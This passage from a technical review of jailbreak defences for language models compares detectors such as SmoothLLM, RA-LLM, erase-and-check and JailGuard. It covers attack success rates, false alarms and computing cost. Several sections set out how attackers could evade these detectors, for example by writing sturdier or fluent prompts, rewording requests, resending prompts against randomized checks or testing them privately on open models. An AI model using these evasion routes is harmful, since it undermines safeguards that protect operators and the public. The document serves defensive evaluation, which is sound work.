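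A test can show none of these signs and still be unsound. Popovic and colleagues point out that the signs don't cover every case of hidden gradients, and criticise researchers who treat their absence as proof. Athalye and colleagues explain that no number of failed attacks can show that a defence is unbreakable, although one successful attack shows that it can fail.

### Fluent attacks aimed at the defended model

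PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo work without gradients. Lin and colleagues ran both against each defended model and compared the results with those for prompts made on the undefended model. These are the success rates on Vicuna, in percent:

| Defence | PAIR, fixed | PAIR, adaptive | AutoDAN-Turbo, fixed | AutoDAN-Turbo, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check | 6 | 18 | 37 | 50 |
| SmoothLLM | 55 | 63 | 52 | 52 |
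| RESTA | 30 | 36 | 44 | 48 |
| Noise search | 0 | 2 | 26 | 33 |

Erase-and-check weakened the most, as PAIR's success rate against it tripled. The noise search, the paper's own method, remained the strongest of the four. An attacker who tries both attacks on each request would succeed on 50% to 68% of requests against erase-and-check and 33% to 35% against the noise search, depending on how much the two attacks' successes overlap.

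Small differences in these results don't mean much. On Qwen2.5, the adaptive version of AutoDAN-Turbo did slightly worse than the fixed one, falling from 53% to 49% against SmoothLLM and from 49% to 46% against RESTA. Knowing about a defence can't hurt an attacker who still has the old prompts, so differences of three or four points must come from chance or from a weak search. If each figure comes from 100 requests, the rise from 26% to 33% against the noise search could also be chance, but the rise from 6% to 18% against erase-and-check is too large to be.

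Most of the same team ran a similar test for another defence in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026). This defence makes random changes to each copy of a prompt, rewrites the copy as ordinary text, and takes a vote on the answers. On Vicuna, adaptive PAIR raised the attack success rate from 52% to 60% against SmoothLLM, from 6% to 12% against erase-and-check, and from 20% to 22% against the best version of the team's own method. Every PAIR figure in the paper is an even percentage, which suggests that each comes from 50 requests. If so, the increase against the team's own method would be a single request.

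Both tests have the same limitation. PAIR always revises its prompts in response to the target's replies, so running it against a defended model gives it better feedback but doesn't redesign it around the detector's weak points. This is close to the practice that Tramèr and colleagues criticised. In these tests, the detectors held up fairly well against an existing attack that received feedback from them, but a purpose-built attack could do much better.

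Neither test adapted GCG. In the smoothing paper, Lin and colleagues say that only black-box attacks can adapt to a defence without gradients, but Athalye and colleagues had beaten such defences for images eight years earlier. Text is harder than images, though, and Nasr and colleagues still find gradient methods unreliable on language models. They generally recommend searches that work directly on the text. But a tester who chooses such a search for this reason needs a strong one and a large enough budget to run it.

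For adversarial suffixes, the most direct evidence is therefore the failed searches against SmoothLLM and RA-LLM, but both may have failed because the search was weak. It is still unknown whether a determined attacker can find suffixes that evade these detectors.

### What each detector depends on

We can also ask what each detector needs to be true of an attack, and whether the attacker can change it.

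| Detector | What it needs | How the attacker can respond |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM, RA-LLM, paraphrasing | A string that stops working when altered | Find a sturdier string, or write a fluent prompt |
| Noise search | A refusal within reach of the search | Find a prompt that still gets answers when disturbed |
| Erase-and-check | A plain request followed by a string of limited length, and a filter that recognises the request | Use a longer string, place it elsewhere, or reword the request |
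| Any detector that judges answers | Correct verdicts from the judge | Obtain harmful answers that the judge misreads |

Fragility is the least reliable of these bases for detection, because it is a property of a string the attacker controls. Lin and colleagues call jailbreak prompts "inherently fragile", but their conclusion limits the claim to prompts made by existing methods. Their evidence supports only the narrower claim, since existing methods don't search for prompts that withstand perturbation.

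An attacker may not need a sturdier suffix, because fluent prompts don't rely on a fragile one. Pratap and colleagues tested defences against jailbreaks that weren't written to defeat them, and predicted beforehand how each defence would fail if its assumption didn't hold. Semantic smoothing votes over rewritten prompts, but a rewrite that preserves a prompt's meaning also preserves an attack that works through that meaning. The jailbreaks' average success rate was 16.0% with semantic smoothing and 13.3% without a defence.

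Self-denoising, which masks words and has the model fill the gaps, had more mixed results. It halved the attack success rate on IBM's Granite 4.1, from 56% to 28%. On Microsoft's Phi-4 the rate rose from 24% to 36%, which could be chance. Pratap and colleagues explain that the most natural way to fill the gaps in a role-play is to restore the role-play. With SmoothLLM, the rate on Phi-4 rose from 24% to 38%. Pratap and colleagues suspect that the typos SmoothLLM adds disturbed the cues that normally make the model refuse.

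The defender can raise erase-and-check's length limit with little extra computation, at least for strings at the end of a prompt. The filter is harder to defend because the attacker chooses the wording of the request. Nasr and colleagues got past three of four stand-alone filters more than 90% of the time and the fourth 71% of the time. Those filters look for planted instructions, so the rates don't apply directly to harmful requests. Still, at least three of the four filters are small classifiers from the same family as erase-and-check's DistilBERT filter.

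Erase-and-check is somewhat harder for an attacker who knows of it to evade, because the filter must also classify every shortened version of the prompt as harmless. Adding more filters may help less than a defender would hope, since Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still worked against several filters combined.

Of the defences discussed here, only erase-and-check has a guarantee that holds whatever suffix the attacker chooses. The guarantee covers short strings added to requests that its filter recognises as harmful. Most fluent attacks fall outside it, so the rise in PAIR's success rate doesn't contradict the theorem.

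### Trying the same prompt again

An attacker can also beat a random defence without any new search, by sending the same prompt repeatedly. If the defence stops the attack with probability $p$ each time, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ tries is

$$1 - p^n$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $n = 100$, this is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or 63%. The table gives the chance that the attacker succeeds at least once:

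| Defence succeeds per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Each retry gives an attacker another chance to get past a randomized defence, an effect that Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call the "Nag Factor" in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. They measured it on randomized smoothing for images. As the attacker kept trying, the defence became less accurate than a version that used the same noise every time, even when each prediction combined 100 noisy copies of the image.

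The 63% figure assumes that every attack prompt has the same 1% chance of getting through on each try. As with the average behind SmoothLLM's certificate, the failures may instead come from a few prompts that always get through, in which case repeating a prompt would not help. Repetition probably helps the attacker mainly with borderline prompts.

RA-LLM makes 20 copies of a prompt, each with parts removed, and rejects the prompt if the model refuses at least five of them. If the model refuses each copy of an attack 40% of the time, the attack gets through on 5% of tries, and an attacker who sends it 20 times has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If the model refuses each copy 70% of the time, the attack gets through about once in 200,000 tries, so resending it is very unlikely to work.

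Making more copies reduces the role of luck. With 100 copies and the same 20% threshold, the first of these attacks would get through less than once in 10,000 tries.

Other detectors are less random. Erase-and-check with a DistilBERT filter always gives the same verdict on the same prompt, because neither the deletions nor the filter is random. The noise search begins with fixed steps towards its anchor tokens, so for a given model only its later, random steps vary between tries. If the protected model's output is sampled at random, that adds some variation too.

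### Fixed randomness, rate limits and account flags

A defender can remove the benefit of resubmitting the same prompt by fixing the random changes made to it. One way is to compute them from the prompt's text and a secret key, so that the same prompt always gets the same typos or deletions. The defender must also fix the randomness in the model's word choices, or its replies could still differ from one try to the next.

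Making the same changes each time a prompt is sent doesn't improve the average detection rate. If each attack prompt used to get through 1% of the time, about 1% of attack prompts will now get through every time and the rest never will. Resending one prompt no longer raises the attacker's chance of success above 1%, but trying 100 different prompts again gives a 63% chance that at least one gets through, if their results are independent.

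A slightly edited prompt also counts as a new one and gets new random changes. The defender can ignore differences in spacing and capital letters when computing the changes, but not every possible rewording. Because suffixes are fragile, an edit may also break the suffix, which helps the defender a little.

Lucas and colleagues used a simpler scheme with the same noise for every input. For two of the three image defences they tested, this made little difference against an attacker with full knowledge. For the third, accuracy under attack was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% with two alternating patterns and 88% with fresh noise each time. An attacker can tune an input to noise that never changes, but shouldn't be able to do so when the changes depend on a secret key and the prompt, because the attacker can't predict them.

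The repetition arithmetic also assumes that tries are easy to make and carry no risk, which Lucas and colleagues say is true of their own setting. If a limit on suspicious prompts allows each account only ten such attempts a day, 100 tries from one account take ten days, and the chance of success on the first day is 9.6%. An attacker with ten accounts can still make all 100 in a day, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to obtain.

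A service can use an attacker's failed tries as evidence by counting the flags on each account. If the detector catches 99% of tries and an account closes at its first flag, an attacker has a 1% chance of success per account and needs 69 accounts for an even chance. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, an ordinary user who sends 300 prompts a month has a 95% chance of at least one flag, so this rule would close nearly everyone's account within a month. If the account instead closes at the twentieth flag in a month, the ordinary user is almost certainly safe, with an average of three flags, but the attacker's chance rises to 18% per account. In practice, false alarms would cluster among people who write about sensitive subjects, and some of them would still reach the limit.

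Flagging also requires a system that detects attacks. SmoothLLM with a judge of harmful content only neutralises attacks, so an attacker could fail 99 times without being flagged.

None of these measures stops an attacker who can test prompts privately. Anyone can run an open model behind a published detector, try prompts there without rate limits or flags, and send the real system only a prompt that nearly always passes. A secret key hides which random changes the real system will make, but this doesn't help against a prompt that passes under almost all of them. Rate limits and flags therefore work best when the attacker can't copy the model, or has only prompts that pass under some of the changes.

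## What does detection cost in false alarms, worse answers and computing?

A detector has to check every prompt, and nearly all prompts are harmless. Its drawbacks therefore mostly affect ordinary users, some of whom have harmless prompts refused.

### How false alarms add up

Erase-and-check flags a prompt if its safety filter labels even one shortened version harmful. If the filter wrongly flags a harmless text with probability $f$, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ checks is

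$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless texts ($f = 1\%$), the 21 checks needed for suffixes of up to 20 tokens give a harmless prompt a 19% chance of causing a false alarm. With the 1,011 checks needed to cover insertions in a 60-token prompt, a false alarm is practically certain. To keep the overall rate at 1%, the filter could wrongly flag only one text in about 2,100 with 21 checks, and one in about 100,000 with 1,011 checks.

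Each shortened version shares most of its words with the one before, so the filter's errors aren't independent. If the filter gave every version of a prompt the same label, 21 checks would raise no more false alarms than one. The filter's true false-alarm rate is therefore probably between 1% and 19%.

Kumar and colleagues' Llama 2 filter lost accuracy on harmless prompts faster when it checked for insertions than when it checked only for suffixes. They stopped at 12 erased tokens because the filter had become much less accurate and much slower. Their DistilBERT filter lost less accuracy, probably because they had trained it on shortened harmless prompts.

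Requiring several refusals before flagging a prompt greatly reduces false alarms. Suppose the model refuses each altered copy of a harmless prompt 1% of the time. A detector that makes 20 copies and flags the prompt at the first refusal would raise a false alarm 18% of the time. If it required four refusals, as RA-LLM does in one version of its rule, it would wrongly flag fewer than one in 20,000 such prompts. But a threshold helps much less with a borderline prompt that the model refuses one time in five.

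### When attacks are rare

Suppose a service receives a million prompts, of which 100 are attacks. A detector with a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate flags 99 attacks and about 10,000 harmless prompts, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. A reviewer who spent a minute on each flag would need 168 hours to find the 99 attacks.

Raising the detection rate to 100% would catch one more attack, while halving the false-alarm rate would remove about 5,000 false flags. The false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01% for half of the flags to be correct. To show with 95% confidence that a detector's rate is that low, a tester would have to run it on about 30,000 harmless prompts without a false alarm.

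The share of attacks in this example is invented, and the conclusion depends on it. If half the prompts from a suspicious account are attacks, 99% of the flags on that account are correct.

### Measured false-alarm rates

The published tests are much smaller than 30,000 prompts:

| Detector | Harmless prompts tested | Wrongly flagged or refused |
|---|---|---|
| Erase-and-check, Llama 2 filter | 520 questions written by ChatGPT | About 3% |
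| Erase-and-check, DistilBERT filter | 120 questions from the same set | About 2% |
| RA-LLM on Guanaco | 150 questions typed into Bing | 8.0%, up from 4.7% without it |
| RA-LLM on Vicuna | The same 150 questions | 1.3%, up from 0.7% without it |
| JailGuard on GPT-3.5 | 6,000 prompts from instruction collections | About 14% |
| Noise search on three models | AlpacaEval and the 541 instructions in IFEval | 0% to 2% |

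Cao and colleagues report that RA-LLM reduced the share of questions answered on Guanaco from 95.3% to 92.0%, or five more refusals in 150 questions. On Vicuna, there was one more refusal. Raising the threshold from 20% to 35% removed the extra refusal on Vicuna but let more attacks through.

Another defence asks each model whether its own reply is harmful. With this defence, Vicuna answered only 68.7% of the questions and Guanaco 41.3%, so RA-LLM raises few false alarms by comparison.

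JailGuard has by far the highest false-alarm rate, although Zhang and colleagues say only that it classified more than 80% of the harmless prompts correctly. At a rate of 14%, a service that received a million harmless prompts would get 140,000 false flags. JailGuard's test set is also the largest, and it includes role-play and logic puzzles as well as plain questions.

The erase-and-check results come from the easiest prompts, which average about 14 tokens. The method erases up to 20 tokens, more than a typical prompt in this set contains, so several of the checks would have run on empty or nearly empty text. DistilBERT's 2% error rate is also based on two errors in 120 prompts, which is consistent with a true rate from 0.2% to 5.9%.

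None of these tests concentrates on harmless requests about sensitive subjects. Their everyday questions probably cause fewer false alarms than requests from people who write about crime, medicine or security would. The harmless half of JailbreakBench would be a better test of a detector that counts refusals.

### Which harmless prompts break

One missing word is enough to spoil a short prompt such as "Do you like apples?", while a longer question usually repeats its subject or gives some context, so it can lose a word and remain clear. The effect also depends on which word is missing. Lin and colleagues point out that deleting "not" changes a sentence far more than deleting "a".

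Random character changes should do more damage to code, figures and names than to ordinary prose, because ordinary prose is more redundant. A model can usually work out what "recpie" means, but it can't recover a missing digit from a phone number. If the defender swaps 10% of the characters, a 40-character line of code has only a 1.5% chance of staying unchanged. If the defender swaps 5%, the chance is 13%.

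SmoothLLM draws its replacements from 100 printable characters, ten of which are digits, so a changed digit usually becomes a letter or symbol, and the damage would be visible. About one time in eleven, a changed digit becomes a different digit, and the model gets a readable prompt with the wrong number in it.

Whether this damage causes a false alarm depends on what the detector measures. RA-LLM checks for refusals. A model that receives broken code will probably try to fix it or give a wrong answer instead of refusing, so RA-LLM would probably let the prompt through and answer the original. JailGuard compares the answers to the altered copies, so it could flag an arithmetic problem whose numbers differ between copies. Zhang and colleagues warn that heavy random changes to harmless prompts cause more false alarms for this reason, and they designed their targeted changes partly to avoid them.

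### Worse answers to altered prompts

SmoothLLM's ordinary version answers an altered copy of the prompt, so the alterations affect the answer even without a false alarm. Robey and colleagues measured this effect on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning. They highlight a fall in Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% when 5% of the characters were altered.

That figure is for patches and 20 copies. With swaps, which stop attacks better, the score was 64.3% with 20 copies and 55.1% with two. Guessing would score 50%, so swaps cut Llama 2's lead over guessing from 26.7 points to 14.3 with 20 copies and to 5.1 with two.

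More copies probably help because the vote can discard replies in which the model says it doesn't understand. With two copies, one such reply is enough to turn the vote against answering.

Robey and colleagues also say that performance with and without the defence was particularly close on two other tests, OpenBookQA and ToxiGen. This is weak evidence that the defence is harmless. On ToxiGen, which asks whether a statement is toxic, Llama 2 scored 51.6% without any defence. Guessing would give about 50%, so the test could show little loss of accuracy. On OpenBookQA, which has four choices per question, Llama 2's score fell from 33.8% to 24.8% with swaps and 20 copies, which is no better than guessing.

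Lin and colleagues found larger losses on IFEval, a collection of instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum number of words. These are the percentages of prompts for which the model followed every instruction:

| Defence | Vicuna | Llama 2 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 38.3 | 61.6 |
| Perplexity filter | 46.4 | 37.9 | 58.1 |
| SmoothLLM | 24.0 | 18.7 | 31.3 |
| Erase-and-check | 26.3 | 21.4 | 34.4 |
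| RESTA | 27.5 | 36.8 | 57.0 |
| Noise search | 47.0 | 37.5 | 61.6 |

SmoothLLM roughly halved every model's IFEval score. IFEval is a harsh test for it because one typo in a required keyword or number can make the whole answer fail. But the losses were even larger on AlpacaEval, which has more ordinary requests. Qwen2.5's AlpacaEval score fell from 68.7 to 17.2.

These figures come from researchers promoting a rival method, who may not have looked for SmoothLLM's best settings. Robey and colleagues' own results also show scores on the same collection falling steadily as more characters change, though they call the loss manageable when no more than 5% of the characters change.

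### What flagging alone should cost

A detector that only flags prompts can pass the original to the model unchanged, so the users it doesn't flag get the same answers as before. If it wrongly flags a share $f$ of harmless prompts, and these are no easier or harder than the rest, a benchmark score $A$ should fall to

$$A' = (1 - f)\,A$$

The noise search fits this well. It flagged 2% of the IFEval prompts on Llama 2, and $0.98 \times 38.3$ is 37.5, the score in the table. On Vicuna and Qwen2.5 it flagged none, and the scores didn't change.

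The version of SmoothLLM that answers the original prompt has the same advantage. Robey and colleagues report that its IFEval scores matched those of the undefended model no matter how many characters they altered in the copies.

Erase-and-check also only flags prompts, yet it lowered IFEval scores almost as much as SmoothLLM did. Solving the formula for $f$ gives a false-alarm rate of 44.0% on Vicuna, 44.1% on Llama 2 and 44.2% on Qwen2.5. The close agreement across three quite different models suggests that the same filter blocked the same prompts each time. If so, erase-and-check wrongly flagged 44% of these instructions, compared with 2% or 3% in its designers' test.

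Lin and colleagues don't report this rate directly, and the AlpacaEval scores imply lower ones, from 20% to 27%. But false alarms add up over repeated checks, which could easily produce rates this high. In the same paper, Llama Guard 3 wrongly flagged 4% of the IFEval prompts when it checked each one once. At that rate, 21 independent checks would wrongly flag 58% of prompts. A defender who wants erase-and-check's guarantee should measure false alarms on real traffic first, since ChatGPT's short questions seem a poor guide.

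### Counting the extra work

The number of extra model runs is a poor measure of cost on its own, because some runs produce a full reply and others only a few words. For a harmless prompt, the detectors need roughly this much work beyond an ordinary answer:

| Detector | Extra runs | Output of each run |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM, two copies | 1 | Full reply |
| SmoothLLM, ten copies | 9 | Full reply |
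| JailGuard | 8 | Full reply |
| RA-LLM | 17 to 20 | Ten tokens |
| Erase-and-check, suffixes up to 20 tokens | 21, of the filter only | A label |
| Noise search | 50 or 300, depending on the budget | Enough text to recognise a refusal |

SmoothLLM with two copies needs the least computing of any entry in the table. With 10% of the characters swapped, it cut GCG's success rate on Llama 2 from 52% to 3.1% and required one extra reply. The main drawback is answer quality. Two copies gave the worst answers on PIQA, where Llama 2 barely beat guessing even with only 5% of the characters changed.

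Robey and colleagues measured 3.66 seconds per prompt with two copies and 4.21 seconds with ten on Vicuna, using swaps. A graphics processor with spare capacity can work on several copies at once, so the extra copies add little time. A busy service would use that capacity for other customers, and a company that rents a model by the token would pay for all ten replies.

RA-LLM reduces computing by generating only ten tokens per copy. Cao and colleagues report that it added 12% to the normal running time on Guanaco and 19% on Vicuna. But they measured this on attack prompts, which RA-LLM can reject as soon as the model has refused four of the 20 copies. If the model refuses 70% of the copies of an attack, that takes about six copies. A harmless prompt takes at least 17, because until then the remaining copies could still produce four refusals.

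Running all 20 copies added 42% to the response time on Guanaco and 44% on Vicuna. Stopping at 17 would reduce this to about 36% and 38%, which is closer to what ordinary users would experience. These answers were long, taking 21 to 30 seconds to write, and the same check would add a much larger percentage to a one-line answer.

Early stopping has the same limitation in the noise search. The jailbreaks it detected took about 3 tries on average on Llama 2, 11 on Vicuna and 18 on Qwen2.5. A harmless prompt goes through every allowed try, because the search ends early only when the model refuses. With a limit of 50 tries, the service with a million prompts would need about 50 million extra runs, nearly all of them on harmless prompts.

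Defenders can also make fewer copies. Zhang and colleagues found that JailGuard's accuracy didn't drop much when they cut the number of copies from eight to four. RA-LLM still worked reasonably well with 10 or 15 copies instead of 20. Erase-and-check also has variants that need less computing, but they lack its guarantee. One of them, GreedyEC, wrongly flagged up to 4% of harmless prompts.

### Long prompts

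Short replies don't help much when the prompt itself is long, because the model has to read every altered copy. Cao and colleagues give a formula for RA-LLM's extra cost as a multiple of the normal cost. With $n$ copies, a share $p$ of tokens dropped, and replies cut off at $t$ tokens, it is at most

$$\frac{n(1-p)\,\ell_{\text{in}}c_{\text{in}} + n\,t\,c_{\text{out}}}{\ell_{\text{in}}c_{\text{in}} + \ell_{\text{out}}c_{\text{out}}}$$

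where $\ell_{\text{in}}$ and $\ell_{\text{out}}$ are the lengths of the prompt and the normal answer, and $c_{\text{in}}$ and $c_{\text{out}}$ are the prices per token.

The prompts averaged 23 tokens and the answers 275. At the GPT-4 prices used, where output cost twice as much as input, the check costs 1.25 times as much as the answer. It adds only 12% to 19% to the running time, but a customer pays for every token even when the copies run side by side.

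If the user pastes in a 3,000-token document and gets an answer of the same length as before, the check costs about 12 times as much as the answer. For longer prompts, the ratio approaches $n(1-p)$, which is 14 at RA-LLM's default settings. The relative prices of reading and generating tokens hardly matter at that length, since almost all the cost is in reading.

The effect of prompt length on erase-and-check's computing time depends on the kind of attack it covers. For suffixes, it makes 21 checks however long the prompt is, although each check takes longer on a longer prompt. The shortened versions are all beginnings of the same text, so a filter that processes text from left to right could process the prompt once and reuse most of that work. DistilBERT can't do this because its representation of each token depends on the tokens that follow.

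For insertions, the number of checks grows with the prompt's length. Kumar and colleagues measured 0.3 seconds per prompt with DistilBERT when erasing up to 30 tokens, but their prompts were so short that there were only about 100 ways to erase an unbroken run, or about 3 milliseconds per check. A 500-token prompt needs 9,811 checks for runs of up to 20 tokens, which would take about half a minute at that speed. Each check would also be slower on the longer prompt, and DistilBERT can't read more than 512 tokens at a time.

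Checking for adversarial tokens scattered through a prompt is practical only for the shortest prompts. Covering six such tokens took 28 seconds per prompt in the same tests. A 60-token prompt would need 56 million checks, which would take at least two days.

### The attacker's costs

Robey and colleagues argue that SmoothLLM needs far fewer queries than the attack it defends against. GCG runs for 500 steps and tries 512 candidates at each, so it uses about 256,000 queries to find one suffix, while SmoothLLM uses no more than 20 per prompt. They describe the difference as five to six orders of magnitude, but at ten queries per prompt it is a factor of 25,600, which is between four and five orders of magnitude.

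The difference in time is smaller than the difference in queries. GCG takes about 90 minutes per suffix on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, which is about 1,300 times as long as the four seconds or so that SmoothLLM takes per prompt on the same hardware. The query count probably exaggerates the gap because each GCG query only scores a candidate suffix, whereas each SmoothLLM query generates a whole reply.

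The comparison also assumes that the attacker finds a new suffix for every attack, but an attacker can reuse a suffix, try it on other requests or publish it. With ten copies, SmoothLLM makes nine extra queries for every prompt, including harmless ones, so after about 28,000 prompts it has made as many extra queries as the attacker needs to find one suffix. The service with a million prompts would make nine million extra queries, enough to find 35 suffixes.

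Other attacks need far fewer queries than GCG. In Chao and colleagues' tests, the random-search attack needed two queries per request on Vicuna once its template was ready. SmoothLLM with ten copies queries the model ten times on each attempt.

A more useful comparison is how much computation the defence adds for the attacker. If an attacker had to run RA-LLM's whole check at every step of GCG, each step would take about 20 times as much computation, and finding one suffix would take the equivalent of roughly five million queries. An attack that already gets past the detector requires no extra computation.

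### Running a cheap check first

A defender can save most of the computing by running the expensive detector only on prompts flagged by a check that needs less computing. Suppose this first check flags 98% of attacks and 5% of harmless prompts. In the service with a million prompts, the detector then runs on about 50,000 of them. If it still catches 99% of the attacks it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless prompts, it flags 97 attacks and 500 harmless prompts, compared with 99 and about 10,000 when it ran on every prompt.

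The example assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes. Under that assumption, missing two attacks to avoid 9,500 false alarms looks like a very good trade. If both checks tend to flag the same harmless prompts, such as questions about poisons, many more of the 10,000 false alarms could remain. The reduction in computing doesn't depend on this assumption.

The choice of fast check also limits which attacks the system can catch. A perplexity filter is an obvious candidate for catching gibberish suffixes. It took 1.45 seconds per prompt in Cao and colleagues' tests, or 7% of the normal running time, and it barely changed the IFEval scores on Vicuna and Llama 2. But fluent jailbreaks have ordinary perplexity, so they would pass the filter and never reach the slower detector. A single-pass check of how likely the model is to refuse would be a better choice against them, if the defender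 can see the model's output probabilities.

Alternatively, the defender can reject whatever the fast check flags and run the slower detector on everything else. This catches attacks that only one of them detects, but it also rejects every harmless prompt that either one flags. It saves almost no computing, because nearly all harmless prompts pass the fast check and still have to go through the slower detector.
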